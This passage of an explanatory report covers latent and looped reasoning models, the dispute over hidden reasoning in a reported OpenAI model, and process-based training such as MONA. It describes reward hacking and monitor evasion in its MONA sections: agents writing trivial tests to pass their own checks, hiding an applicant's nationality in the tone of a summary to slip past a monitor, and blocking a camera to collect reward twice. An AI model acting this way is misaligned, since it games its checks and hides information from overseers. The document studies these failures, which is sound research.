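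The other rows cast doubt on this explanation. A version that went through the same training stages but had no latent vectors scored 95.5 per cent, achieving 18 points of the 19.5-point gain. A version with blank tokens, which carry no information, did almost as well as Coconut. Gradually removing the written steps seems to have produced most of the gain. Hao and colleagues accept that computational capacity may not have limited the models on these puzzles.

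On GSM8K, Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with blank tokens, so the vectors clearly helped. It scored 8.8 points lower than the version with written reasoning. Both had the same number of parameters and learned from the same problems, but the comparison was unequal because written reasoning used about three times as many steps per answer. Coconut achieved two-thirds of written reasoning's improvement over answering directly. When the researchers shortened the written reasoning, its accuracy fell faster than Coconut's did.

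These results also test the bandwidth argument. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so 25 written tokens convey at most 390 bits. Coconut used six vectors on these problems, which can hold about 74,000 bits at 16 bits per number, even in the smallest GPT-2. Written reasoning still gave better answers, probably because writing 25 tokens takes more passes through the model than producing six vectors.

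Coconut also depended on readable reasoning to learn. Without the gradual training stages, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly worse than answering with no reasoning. Training was slow. A model can learn from every token of a finished text at once, but Coconut has to compute each vector before it can start on the next, so six vectors take seven passes in a row. Later work has stayed with small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used models of up to four billion parameters to rebuild Coconut and CODI, a method that trains a model's activations to match those of a teacher that reasons in words.

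### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues described a model that writes ordinary tokens but can do more computation before each one. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 loops, information passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens.

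During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random so that users could later choose how long the model should compute. They also gave the block the original input again on every loop, which kept the calculation stable, but only after two failed runs. In the first, the activations became identical for every token in a text. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, and 32 loops predicted text no better than one.

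To see what the loops contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model that passed through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 10.2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the single-pass model solved 2.2 per cent. They report that the advantage was largest on harder tasks and small on questions that need only recall. Their results only partly fit this description, since the looped model led by 7.4 points on SciQ, their example of a recall test, but by 2.2 points on the harder ARC challenge set.

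The twins had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model ran 132 layers for each token and its twin ran eight. The experiment therefore shows that a model of fixed size improves if it computes for longer. The evidence is less favourable to looping when the alternative is to spend the same computing on a larger ordinary model. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training the looped model took about as much computing per token as a 32-billion-parameter Transformer would need. Over 0.8 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly the same total as for OLMo-2, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model trained on four trillion. OLMo-2 solved 66.2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the finished looped model 42.1 per cent. This comparison isn't conclusive, because OLMo-2 had more carefully chosen data and the looped model was an academic team's only full-scale run.

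The looped model reached those scores while also writing out its steps. Geiping and colleagues present recurrent depth as an addition to the chain of thought. They hope it will capture spatial thinking, physical intuition and other reasoning that people find hard to put into words. If it did, a rule requiring written reasoning could exclude whole strategies, a loss that average scores tend to hide. But their benchmarks consist of text questions on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, which don't test for such reasoning.

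### Ouro: looped models trained on more data

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) described Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Geiping's model. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers up to four times per token. After each loop, a small added network estimates whether to stop, so that easy tokens can use less computing. The researchers started with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable.

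They then taught the models to write long chains of thought and compared them with Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| BeyondAIME (harder competition problems) | 39.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.7 | 54.5 | 59.1 |

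Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro matches models two to three times its size. But the 2.6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only two of five tests, and clearly worse on the other three.

The two models in this comparison differed in size, computation per token and training data. Ouro has a third as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but with four loops it computes about as much per token as a ten-billion-parameter model. It was trained on about a fifth as much text. By a rough count, its pretraining took less than a third as much computing in total, which is evidence in favour of looping. But Ouro's later training concentrated on mathematics and programming and included many worked questions and answers, so its advantage on mathematics could come from that material.

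Zhu and colleagues separated these factors in a smaller experiment in the same paper. They trained a 12-layer model and several shallower models that repeated their layers until they had also applied 12 in total. Each model had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression, replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23, and give the answer immediately, without written steps.

| Model | Up to 10 operations (per cent correct) | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
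|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, two loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, four loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 layers, six loops | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, one pass | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |

The models in the first four rows all use the same amount of compute and have the same training budget. On the longest expressions, a model with three layers looped four times scored 92.2 per cent, while one with 12 separate layers scored 34.8 per cent, despite storing four times as many layers. This is the best evidence that looping can improve reasoning at equal compute. Looping probably helps because the task repeats one operation, which a looped model has to learn only once. Ordinary work is less repetitive, and the experiment doesn't compare looping with written steps, which would probably make the task easy.

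Looping did not increase how many facts a model could store. When the researchers trained small models on invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual information per parameter. Replacing separate layers with loops leaves a model with fewer parameters, so it stores fewer facts.

More loops did not always improve accuracy, either. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 3 per cent of AIME 2024 problems with one loop, 70 per cent with three and 65 per cent with four. With eight loops, more than it used in later training, it solved 39 per cent. Making the model reason for ten times as long would require new training as well as more loops, and training had already become unstable at eight.

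The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, the method behind most recent progress in reasoning, but saw no significant gains. Letting the model stop early conflicted with fast text-generation software, which is built for every token to take the same path through the network. Training with a fixed four loops ran smoothly but didn't help. The researchers suspected that models this small, already trained on millions of worked examples, had little left to gain.

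### Results from 2026

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports more success with reinforcement learning on Ouro. Its method rewards the intermediate loops as well as the final output. This resembles process supervision, except that people cannot read the intermediate steps to check them. On the 2026 AIME problems, the trained Ouro model scored 26.7 per cent. Qwen3 models trained with ordinary GRPO scored 3.33 per cent at four billion parameters and zero at 1.7 billion.

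The gap is large, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the scores correspond to eight correct answers against one. The scores are also low for both families compared with Zhu and colleagues' tests, in which Ouro and Qwen3-4B each solved about half of the 2025 problems. Perhaps the later test left less room for written reasoning, which would make extra computation inside the network more valuable. Ouro also used considerably more compute per token, and the paper describes the result as a trade-off between compute and accuracy.

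The main practical objection to looping is the extra time and memory it takes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop is another full pass through the looped layers, so the wait for each token grows with the number of loops. A Transformer also stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and the standard method keeps a separate store for each loop, so four loops take four times the memory. As a partial remedy, Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's store while writing an answer. This lowered its score on MATH-500 from 82.4 to 80.4 per cent and left its GSM8K score almost unchanged.

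Another method, which takes less compute, loops the layers of a finished model without training it again. According to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, Chen and colleagues (2026) gained 2.6 percentage points this way on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, with a four-billion-parameter model, but at most 1.1 points with a 30-billion-parameter model. Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, tried the method in October 2026 on two Qwen3.8 models, with 27 and 125 billion parameters. None of the dozens of settings it tried raised accuracy by more than chance variation, and several lowered it, one by 0.59 points.

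The Digisensus test is a company's own work, without outside review, and the models answered without written reasoning. Its results fit the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results, where the benefit was smaller in the larger model. The test provides little evidence about models trained with loops from the start, such as Ouro.

### What OpenAI changed in GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Pachocki replied to the report the same day without denying it. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's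 Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI has not published the design, and a week after the report, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

The reports describe the benefit differently. Hashim writes that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn writes that it reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when businesses complain about the cost of frontier models. The first claim fits the research, since a looped layer performs the computation of several layers while taking up the memory of one.

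The second claim also assumes that the model writes less, because running a layer twice takes twice the computing. Suppose a model answers a question with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and one pass per token. If a new version loops all its layers twice, it has to answer in fewer than 500 tokens to save any computing. Looping only some of the layers would require a smaller reduction, but any saving over a model with the same stored layers would still have to come from writing less, so the customer would save only by leaving the monitor less text to read.

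### How much a factor of two allows

Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023, before models routinely wrote long chains of thought, and could do little in a single pass. Hashim concludes that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

Astral Codex Ten explains the number with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight steps. This model raises no more concern about hidden reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer model, which developers were always free to build. OpenAI went from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody objected on safety grounds.

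OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If it were 120, the deepest model consistent with Pachocki's statement would have 240. A plan that takes 1,000 layers of sequential computation would need nine passes on the older model and five on the newer one, so the minimum number of tokens written between passes would fall from eight to four. The newer model would still have to write, but a monitor would have fewer chances to detect the plan.

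Better pretraining, like greater depth, lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI does not attribute Astra's lower monitorability to recurrent depth.

Alexander offers several reasons why OpenAI doesn't use far more loops if they help. One is that a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer adds room for more. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to estimate the gains in generations, where one generation is a step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its guess was 0.03 generations for doubling the depth with loops and about 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. Neither figure was measured, but their direction agrees with Ouro's results on memory.

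Another reason is that a fixed amount of compute has to be split between thinking before each token and producing more tokens. Past some point, another loop helps less than another written step. Models also learn to reason in words from the human writing they train on, but they have no comparable stock of examples of reasoning in vectors. Coconut failed without its written stages, which supports this point.

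If the best balance lies at about two loops, OpenAI gives up nothing by stopping there. If OpenAI stopped early to keep the reasoning legible, as its researchers told Fortune, it is giving up some capability, a loss known as a monitorability tax, and a competitor could gain by using more loops. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

### The dispute among researchers

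The first commentators assumed the worst. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless", noting that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

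Some people changed their minds after Pachocki gave his number. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, had called the news very bad if true, but after the reply he described the change as only a minor increase in hidden depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of a gradual move to many loops was serious. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were similarly less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

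Some critics object even to a small step. Hashim reports that they want a norm that no developer trades monitorability for performance, and such a norm is easier to defend if nobody breaks it at all. But a ban on recurrence would forbid an eight-step loop while allowing eight ordinary layers, which hide just as much reasoning. A limit on serial depth would treat the two alike. It would also reduce capability more, because it would restrict deeper ordinary models as well, and ordinary layers probably add more capability than loops do.

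Astra arrived about six months earlier than the comparable model in *AI 2027*, but its reasoning in vectors is much more limited. The scenario's model can pass vectors from one step to the next for any number of steps, while Astra, according to Pachocki, loops only briefly before it has to write text.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the three had raised concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers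 dispute this account.

### The missing comparison

Astra is clearly stronger than its predecessor. Raschka found it better in almost every category he considered, though its lead on an independent index of coding tasks was modest. We can't attribute any of this improvement to recurrent depth, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

An ablation, in which researchers train the same system with one component removed and measure the difference, would settle the matter. OpenAI would need an ordinary model with the same number of stored layers as Astra to show what the loops add. It would also need a model with as many real layers as Astra has steps, to show whether the loops merely substitute for extra layers while storing fewer of them. It would then have to compare all three using the same total compute per answer, including the compute used to write tokens. Repeating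 this with more loops would show how much capability the company gives up by stopping at a factor of two.

No such ablation for Astra is publicly known as of October 2026. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture. Understanding AI could say only that the change "seems to make the models more capable". The measured gains come from models with at most a few billion parameters, and the Digisensus result is a reason not to assume the gains carry over to larger models.

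No other developer is known to have put recurrent depth into a frontier model by then, but this is weak evidence that none had, because companies seldom publish their architectures. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's only because someone told a reporter.

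## Agents rewarded for steps a person approves, not for results

An agent takes a series of actions, such as sending an email, reading the reply and editing a file. Training on results lets it discover sequences of actions that no person would have thought of. Some are excellent, and others exploit a flaw in how the developer measures success. Several researchers have proposed rewarding an agent only for actions that a person judges sensible before seeing how they turn out. An agent trained this way might do well on familiar work but never learn some strategies.

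### Ought's case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made an early case for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They define a process-based system as one that breaks its task into parts people can understand, with people supervising each reasoning step directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system to improve its final results, whatever the parts end up doing. Most real systems fall between the two.

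One of their examples is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers and checks each study's participants, design and risk of bias. It then discards the weak studies and combines the rest. A developer can train each of these steps on human demonstrations or feedback without finding out whether the supplements helped anyone.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected such systems to be safer because they don't depend on a score that an AI could learn to game. A capable system trained on results will raise its score in whatever way is easiest, which might mean tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people understand what each part does, and each part does only a little unexplained computation, the system has less opportunity to do this.

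They also thought process-based systems could compete on tasks whose results arrive late or never, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, designing government policy or doing alignment research. Nobody has enough results from thirty-year forecasts to train on, so a developer loses little capability by supervising the process instead. The case is weaker for systems that give business advice, because a rival could train on actual returns.

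The two authors conceded that training a whole system on a single measure nearly always improves that measure more than supervising the system's steps does. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and later abandoned them for end-to-end training. A reader of Ought's post suggested that developers might do better to use their limited human supervision to specify the desired outcome. That objection is reasonable when the outcome can be observed and the measure is just crude, but it doesn't help with a thirty-year forecast, because developers can't observe the outcome in time to train on it.

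### What supervisors cannot recognise

The most detailed objection comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) examines a version of the idea described by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI system thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. People occasionally stop it there and judge how good the proposal looks, without carrying it out. Training uses their judgment to adjust only the thinking done since the previous step. Unlike Ought's version, this one allows hours of unreadable thinking before each proposal.

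Byrnes agreed that this would prevent training from reinforcing small harmful acts that nobody noticed. But he thought the alignment tax for a system powerful enough to transform the world might be "potentially infinite", because the system might be unable to do anything significant.

He begins with how little such an agent would care about its project. He compares it to an employee writing an email who believes that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge the email on how sensible it seems. Even a lazy employee normally cares a little about the reply, since someone will have to deal with it. This agent would consider the reply only if the boss might have anticipated it.

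Supervisors would therefore have to supply all the direction. If an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel, the question could be right, but an auditor who has not followed the design can't tell. Checking that the proposal is reasonable isn't enough, because the agent is not trying to advance the project. The auditor has to be able to pick the useful proposal out of a thousand or a million similar-looking ones, and might have to redo much of the project first.

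Information-gathering is harder still. In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor cannot see whether the agent is really unsure, so training rewards requests that seem likely to clear up its confusion, whether or not they actually would. Byrnes considers this a severe handicap because he thinks working things out is central to getting anything done.

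The agent also could not act on knowledge that its supervisors lack. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. A supervisor judging it in advance would have rated it poorly. More thorough AI-assisted audits would reduce this loss of capability, but Byrnes doubted that they would eliminate it.

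Byrnes assumed that future systems would learn mostly by reinforcement from their own experience, as he thinks people do, and he warned that his argument might not apply to language models. He also thought that rewarding approved steps might not make the AI systems of 2023 less capable, and might even make them more capable. A language model has already learned much from human writing about which steps are useful, so its supervisors may only need to choose among sensible proposals. His argument becomes stronger as an agent moves beyond what that writing can teach it.

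### How MONA assigns credit

In January 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which introduces and tests a training method of this kind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores the rewards of later steps, but the overseer, the person or model giving approval, considers a step's future effects.

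Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation s_i to choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j=i+1}^{T} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j) ].

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum adds the rewards of all later steps up to the last one, T, and E averages over the ways events could unfold. The factor γ, at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

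r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward if the program passes them. The tests can be thorough or trivial, and both kinds are correct, but the overseer prefers thorough ones.

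| Choice at the first step | Immediate reward | Approval | Reward at the second step | Total under ordinary training, γ = 1 | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Given the same rewards, ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easy. MONA still trains the agent to pass the tests at the second step, but it gives the first step no credit for that success, so it favours the thorough tests.

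Training that grades each step can still reward a step for what comes later. In DeepSeekMath's version of process supervision, the advantage for each token included the scores of all later steps, so training could reinforce a step for setting up a high score later. MONA stops later scores from affecting how a step is reinforced. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. It does not address single actions that mislead the overseer.

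### Three places to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In two of the environments, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024.

The coding environment resembled the example above. The agent wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, and a language model rewarded it for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

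After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more observed reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither agent had seen. The researchers published these scores only as curves, from ten runs of each method.

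In the loan environment, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

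The MONA agent reached roughly that limit, and the ordinary agent scored almost perfectly. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote a more favourable summary for a Welsh teacher than for an English teacher with identical finances, though neither summary mentioned nationality.

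The agent used this secret code even without the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Readable text may therefore not stay informative just because it is left free of penalties, as Baker and colleagues recommend for chains of thought.

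The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with one of them. Ordinary training taught the agent to do this. MONA taught it to push in only one box, even when it started from a strategy that always cheated.

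### The cost depends on what is counted

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact rates for that environment, taken from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent did what they wanted in 99.9 per cent and never cheated.

At these rates, the MONA agent scores 0.91 points lower than the ordinary agent on the observed reward, but 0.92 points higher on the designers' own measure of the result they wanted. The observed reward is 1 for each box in the hole, so the ordinary agent averages about 1.91 and the MONA agent 1.00, ignoring a small penalty for each move. The designers' measure gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so the ordinary agent averages about 0.08 and the MONA agent still averages 1.00.

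| Environment | Reward the system observed | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Ordinary training scored higher | MONA did better on unseen tests |
| Loans | Ordinary training near 1, MONA about 0.4 | Only MONA ignored nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Ordinary training 1.91, MONA 1.00 | Ordinary training 0.08, MONA 1.00 |

The loan result is the least clear-cut. Ignoring nationality lowers the share of correct decisions from nearly 100 per cent to about 70, which a lender would notice. Whether this drop counts as a loss of capability from MONA depends on whether the lender had already accepted it for the sake of fairness.

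A developer who looks only at the training reward will therefore conclude that MONA reduces performance, even when it produces the better agent. In their blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that a good separate evaluation could reveal the difference. Without one, the developer has to decide how far to trust the reward.

However, all three environments were built so that the extra reward was undeserved. None contained a good strategy that the overseer would fail to appreciate, so the experiments could not measure the loss Byrnes described. In the invented example, the choice with an approval of 0.1 could instead be an unusual but brilliant opening, and the later reward of 1.0 could be genuine. An agent trained with MONA would still reject that choice, and there would then be a loss by either measure.

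### What the overseer has to know

The MONA paper includes two theorems about what good approval could achieve. If the overseer's approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible strategy, MONA learns a strategy that is just as good. If it equals the expected future reward when some expert takes over after the action, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Unlike an agent that copies the expert, a MONA agent can improve on the expert because it considers every available action and takes the one that would leave the expert in the best position.

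These results counter the claim that an agent rewarded for approval can never surpass its supervisor, but they don't resolve most of Byrnes's objection. The overseer must know the value of every action the agent might take, including those the expert would never try, and the auditor in Byrnes's example doesn't know the value of the question about the bolts.

Imperfect approval can still work. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started with perfect approval, calculated from a strategy that already solved the task properly, and then added random errors. The agent failed more often when the errors were larger. Optimizing a few steps ahead restored much of the agent's ability without cheating, but when training optimized too far ahead, the agent cheated again. Outside a toy environment, a developer would have to guess how many steps are too many.

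Approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. That rules out cheap automatic labels such as Math-Shepherd's, which come from finishing a solution many times and checking the answers. The researchers tested what happens when approval does depend on later outcomes. In the loan environment, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to sway the copy through tone, and nationality again determined the decisions.

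Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to construct approval. In the most cautious, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive method, which the researchers expect to suit many cases, is to predict whether the action will be useful if the agent carries on. This allows more strategies, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might predict a high reward without warning anyone. In the least cautious method, the overseer observes the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

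An agent can also explain an unfamiliar action before the overseer judges it. This matters for Byrnes's objection because overseers then only have to understand a good idea, not come up with it. But the agent could also win approval with a persuasive but false explanation, and MONA does not prevent this.

The MONA paper accepts that a move like AlphaGo's would still be difficult or impossible to learn with this method, because its value surprised people. Players came to understand the move after the game, so an overseer today might approve one like it. But they could study it only because a program trained on results had played it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most cheating. They thought giving up unexpected good strategies would make sense for much more capable systems whose plans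 nobody could reliably evaluate.

### From perfect approval to learned approval

The near-perfect result in Camera Dropbox came from an overseer that knew the right solution. Heath replaced that overseer with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent when the overseer knew the solution.

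Short training may explain most of that gap. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, while DeepMind's trained for about a million. Most settings were tried only once, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The result therefore does not show how much capability an agent loses when approval is learned, or whether cheating would return with longer training.

A commenter on the DeepMind blog post proposed an untested design for language-model agents that applies MONA to the steps of a chain of thought. Two AI debaters would argue over which of two possible next steps is better, and a human rater would choose. The rater would mark down any leap they could not follow, even a correct one, and favour several smaller steps to the same conclusion. This would reward legibility directly but make the reasoning longer.

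Another commenter imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion actions of about ten tokens each, with a 10,000-token debate to judge each action. That would take 1,000 tokens of judging for every token of action. Rohin Shah, one of the post's authors, suggested judging larger steps of perhaps 100 actions each. With debates of the same length, the ratio would fall to ten to one, though larger steps also give the agent more room to cheat. Shah thought weaker agents would need only an ordinary human or AI overseer, with no debate.

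Shah also expected the overseer's occasional mistakes to do limited damage. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the agent can go back at the next step and click the booking link. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many such errors. The aeroplane example is harder, because a wasted question to a supplier may not look like a mistake even after the reply arrives. Shah expected an agent trained this way to be useful but somewhat inefficient, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on results.

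## The argument that opaque optimisation will win

Shah took no position on how an agent trained on approval would compare with one trained on results. Other writers think competition will favour systems that nobody can follow. Parts of their argument appear in several essays, and together they amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that is free to use any strategy can use every legible one, and others besides.
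2. Some of those other strategies work better than any legible one.
3. Customers, investors and governments favour the developers whose systems perform best.
4. Developers who insist on legibility will therefore lose, unless something else pays for it.

A strategy here is any way of completing a task, including the reasoning behind it. If S is the set of all strategies, L is the set of legible ones and R(s) is the reward that strategy s earns, then

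max_{s∈S} R(s) ≥ max_{s∈L} R(s).

This inequality follows from the first premise alone, and it allows the two sides to be equal. The second premise makes the left side larger, but perhaps by very little. Developers who insist on legibility will lose only if the difference is big enough for customers to notice.

### Where the premises come from

The historical evidence for this argument usually comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and a more general method that used more computing overtook theirs. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people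 understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that methods that can use more computing keep improving because computing keeps getting cheaper.

Sutton was writing about building human knowledge into AI systems, not about legibility or safety. His lesson applies most directly to training that rewards steps because people approve of them, and it fits DeepSeek's decision to reward only R1-Zero's answers. It applies less clearly to a chain of thought when training doesn't reward the steps themselves. Requiring a model to reason in text limits where it reasons, but the model can still discover its own methods, as R1-Zero did when it learned to write "wait" and check its work without being taught to.

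The first premise comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern. A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern argues that an agent can always match a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps, because it can choose to only answer questions.

Gwern also makes the economic argument that human review limits how fast a system can act. If a human reviewer accounts for a fraction p of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the decision at most 1/p times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can therefore never become more than twice as fast. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because their opponents' human members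 made mistakes.

The speed argument matters for systems that must wait for a person's approval while they work. It hardly applies to MONA, whose overseer judges steps only during training, or to a chain of thought that an automated monitor reads as fast as the model writes it. One critic of Gwern's essay expected tools and agents to specialise, with most of the intelligence coming from very large models trained to predict fixed data. Today's reasoning models partly support both sides, because developers pretrain them on text and then improve them by reinforcement learning.

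In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for the second premise, based on what he called inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also happens to report it. People can test a model's predictions of what Alice will say against what she says. The model may also represent what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of that. Christiano feared that inaccessible information would be a competitive advantage. An AI system pursuing a simple goal could plan with all the information it had, while people who wanted an outcome they couldn't easily measure could choose only among plans they could evaluate.

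Christiano gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and rule out a large range of things the system could do. This is close to Byrnes's objection about supervisors who cannot recognise a good step. But Christiano presented it as a problem to solve, and thought there was a reasonable chance someone would find a way round it.

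Hubinger, whose term "performance competitiveness" often appears in these debates, asked whether the system each safety proposal produced could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A system can meet that standard without being the best available, and he did not claim that opaque systems would win. A system confined to science and engineering would fail at many jobs, but he thought it might be an acceptable substitute if people mainly wanted cures for diseases or new materials. The third premise is weaker than it looks in a market where the second-best product still sells.

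### Whether training finds the better strategy

The best strategy in a large set is at least as good as the best in any part of that set, but training may not find it. Suppose a task has 1,000 legible strategies, of which 10 work well. Removing the legibility requirement expands the set to a million strategies, including the same 10 and another 90 that work even better. A search that tries 100 strategies at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10 good strategies among the 1,000 legible ones. Among the million, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 100 that work well or better.

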